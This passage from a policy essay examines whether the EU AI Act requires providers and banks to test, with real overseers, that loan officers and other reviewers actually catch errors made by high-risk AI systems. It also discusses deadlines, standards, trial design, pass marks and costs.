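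Article 9 doesn't mention a trial with overseers, though one could argue that a provider needs one to know whether people can oversee its system. A company that sells credit scores could check that the override button works and that the screen shows reasons for each score, then conclude that it has complied, without ever finding out whether loan officers catch any mistakes.

For most systems in Annex III, nobody outside the company has to check that conclusion before the system goes on sale. Under the original text of Article 43, which the EU has since amended, providers assess their own systems in every area except biometrics. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has reduced risks and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

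Article 26 sets out deployers' duties. A bank must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. None of these duties requires the bank to measure how many errors its officers catch. A bank that follows the governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty.

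The Act gives providers two optional ways to collect evidence. One is a regulatory sandbox, in which a provider develops and tests a system under a public authority's supervision. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that marks recent changes, providers in a sandbox can reuse personal data collected for other purposes, but only for certain systems in the public interest, in areas such as health, transport and public services. They can't use these data in a way that affects decisions about the people concerned. This permission could help researchers who want doctors to judge old scans, but it doesn't cover live decisions or ordinary commercial lending.

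Providers can also test a system in real-world conditions before it goes on sale, under Article 60. The provider needs an approved plan, informed consent from the test subjects and a way to reverse or disregard the AI's output. A test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to another six. With the extension, a provider could run the year-long trial that Wang and Baiocchi propose.

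Asking for consent could distort the results, though. Loan officers who learn the purpose of the test may check more carefully than usual, and applicants who agree to take part may have simpler finances than those who refuse. The Act relaxes the consent rule only for some law enforcement tests.

A new provision, Article 60a, lets EU countries allow similar tests of AI in products such as machinery and cars. The stated purpose is to verify that these systems meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. The Act therefore now expressly allows live tests of human oversight in some products, but doesn't require them.

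### Later deadlines and an unfinished standard

Providers now have more time to prepare. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

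Whether a system must meet the requirements also depends on when it goes on sale. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that Annex III systems already on the market before December 2027 will have to meet them only if someone substantially modifies the systems afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that buys a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the system having to meet Article 14.

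The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk, so they include no method for testing oversight. The consultation on them closed on 23 June, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leaves the requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of providers and deployers, to later guidelines.

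A European standard on human oversight could have more influence. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted exceptional measures to speed up their delayed work on AI, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft on oversight, came out on 7 August 2026, and the public had until 7 October to comment. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but they have a strong incentive to do so. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission finds that a finished standard reflects the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it get a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities will presume that they comply with the parts of the law it covers.

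The draft has a clause called "Testing for automation bias". Judging by DIN's table of contents, it takes up less than a page, so it can hardly contain a detailed protocol. A test of automation bias alone would also miss under-reliance. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market and isn't specific to any sector. It is therefore unlikely to specify how many errors a loan officer or a radiologist should catch.

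### Cost, varied workplaces and easy tests

Testing oversight on people costs much more than filling in a checklist. Langer and colleagues point out that the tests require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that companies may have to repeat them when the AI or the staff change. If 200 loan officers judge 50 applications each and spend five minutes on each application, the trial takes about 833 hours of their time, not counting design and analysis. A company that sells its credit score to 100 banks can afford this more easily than one with a single customer.

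Exempting small providers would be hard to justify, because a small company's faulty score can harm an applicant as much as a large company's. The Act already applies Articles 9 and 14 to smaller companies, though it lets them simplify their quality management and lowers their assessment fees. Vague rules also cost money, and Langer and colleagues note that uncertainty about what counts as compliance may be worst for small businesses, which can't afford a department to deal with it. A standard test could reduce that uncertainty, and several small providers could share one group of officers.

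Langer and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches, with an experiment if the checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but a bank could meet every item on the checklist while its officers missed most errors. It would be safer to decide which systems need an experiment by how much harm they could do.

A provider's trial also can't show how well oversight will work for every deployer. One bank may give its officers ten minutes per application and another only two. The law could require the provider to show that trained people can catch the AI's typical mistakes using its screen, and require each bank to check its own officers with fictitious applications. The provider's trial would be most informative if the participants missed the mistakes, because officers who can't catch errors with plenty of time and no targets are unlikely to catch them in a busy branch, unless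 the trial left out information they would have at work.

Companies might also design tests they are sure to pass, for example by seeding absurd errors, recruiting their best staff or warning participants to expect many mistakes. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend it afterwards as the best possible. It would help to register the test plan in advance and to let an outside body choose the seeded errors from the system's known failures.

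A badly chosen target would be harder to fix. Suppose the law required officers to catch 80% of wrong recommendations. The officers in the earlier example catch 40%, but they could meet the target without improving their judgement, by rejecting everything that looks slightly suspicious. According to the signal detection model, they would then also reject 29% of the right recommendations, and their accuracy would fall to 72%, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

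### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

Some reasons for involving a person have little to do with average accuracy. A rejected applicant may want someone to listen to their explanation, give reasons for the decision and take responsibility for it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) partly protects this interest. Where it allows an organisation to make a serious decision about someone by purely automated means, it generally gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

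A trial in which routine review lowered accuracy would not refute these reasons, but they don't show that someone should review every case. A bank could instead assign most of its officers to appeals, where they would have a specific complaint to investigate and often new evidence from the applicant. Researchers could test this arrangement too, by measuring how many wrong refusals the officers reverse and how many correct ones they uphold. Appeals can't replace all other checks, because some people never complain, and someone who gets a loan they can't afford has no reason to appeal at the time.

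Accountability is a weaker argument for keeping an untested overseer. If officers can't realistically spot the AI's errors, holding them responsible for those errors mainly protects the bank and the provider, as Green fears. It may not improve the decisions either, since simply telling people they were responsible had no clear benefit in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment.

### What drug trials and device testing suggest

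A company that wants to sell a new drug normally has to pay for randomised trials that compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. It chooses the main outcome in advance and submits the results to a regulator, which decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A similar system would suit tests of oversight in one respect, because the AI's provider would pay for the tests but a regulator would judge the results. But a drug's ingredients stay the same after approval, whereas a provider may update its AI every few weeks. It would be impractical to repeat a test on the scale of a drug trial for each update.

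Usability testing of medical devices is a closer match. The maker of an insulin pump, for example, watches typical users carry out important tasks in realistic conditions, looks for mistakes that could hurt a patient, and changes the design to prevent them. US guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each group of users. With 15 people, a mistake that 10% of users make has about a 79% chance of showing up at least once.

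A test with 15 people is enough to find a confusing screen, but not to measure how well oversight works. If each person saw one wrong recommendation and about half of them caught it, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points either way. It would make sense to weed out bad designs with small tests first and save larger trials for systems that could do the most harm.

### Who would run the test, and what a failure would mean

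The provider could pay for the test and supply the system, as in drug trials, while an independent assessor approved the plan, chose the errors to include and checked the results. For most Annex III systems, the Commission would have to use its power to extend outside assessment, or lawmakers would have to amend the Act. Either way, the EU would need many more assessors who know how to run experiments on people.

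Providers should not set their own pass mark. A banking regulator would be better placed to decide how many good applicants a lender may turn away to avoid one bad loan. The regulator would also have to choose a standard of fairness. These are value judgements, and someone must make them before an experiment can measure performance against them.

The pass mark should not reward small trials. If an arrangement passes unless the trial shows statistically significant harm, the easiest way to pass is to test very few people. Suppose officers are right 90% of the time alone and 85% with the AI. With 100 independent decisions in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about nine points, so the trial would probably miss the harm. With 2,000 in each group, the margin is about two points. Drug regulators avoid this problem by requiring evidence of a benefit, or that any loss is smaller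 than a limit set in advance.

After a failure, the provider could change the screen or the training and test again. If that didn't help, and officers still did worse with the AI than they would alone, the bank should stop using it. If they did better than they would alone but worse than the AI would by itself, the bank would do better to keep the AI and cut back routine review, while still hearing appeals and checking a sample of decisions.

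The Act may already allow such a change. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision, and the draft standard has a section on retrospective review. But the Act requires some form of human oversight even if it works poorly, so Walter's idea of prohibiting oversight that fails would need new legislation. The GDPR also restricts when a bank can leave lending decisions entirely to software.

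A pass should not be permanent, because a short trial can't show whether officers will still be checking the AI's advice a year later. Article 43 already requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which would be a natural time to repeat the test. That rule would not cover smaller updates or officers gradually paying less attention, so regulators could also require deployers to report each year how their officers perform on fictitious applications.
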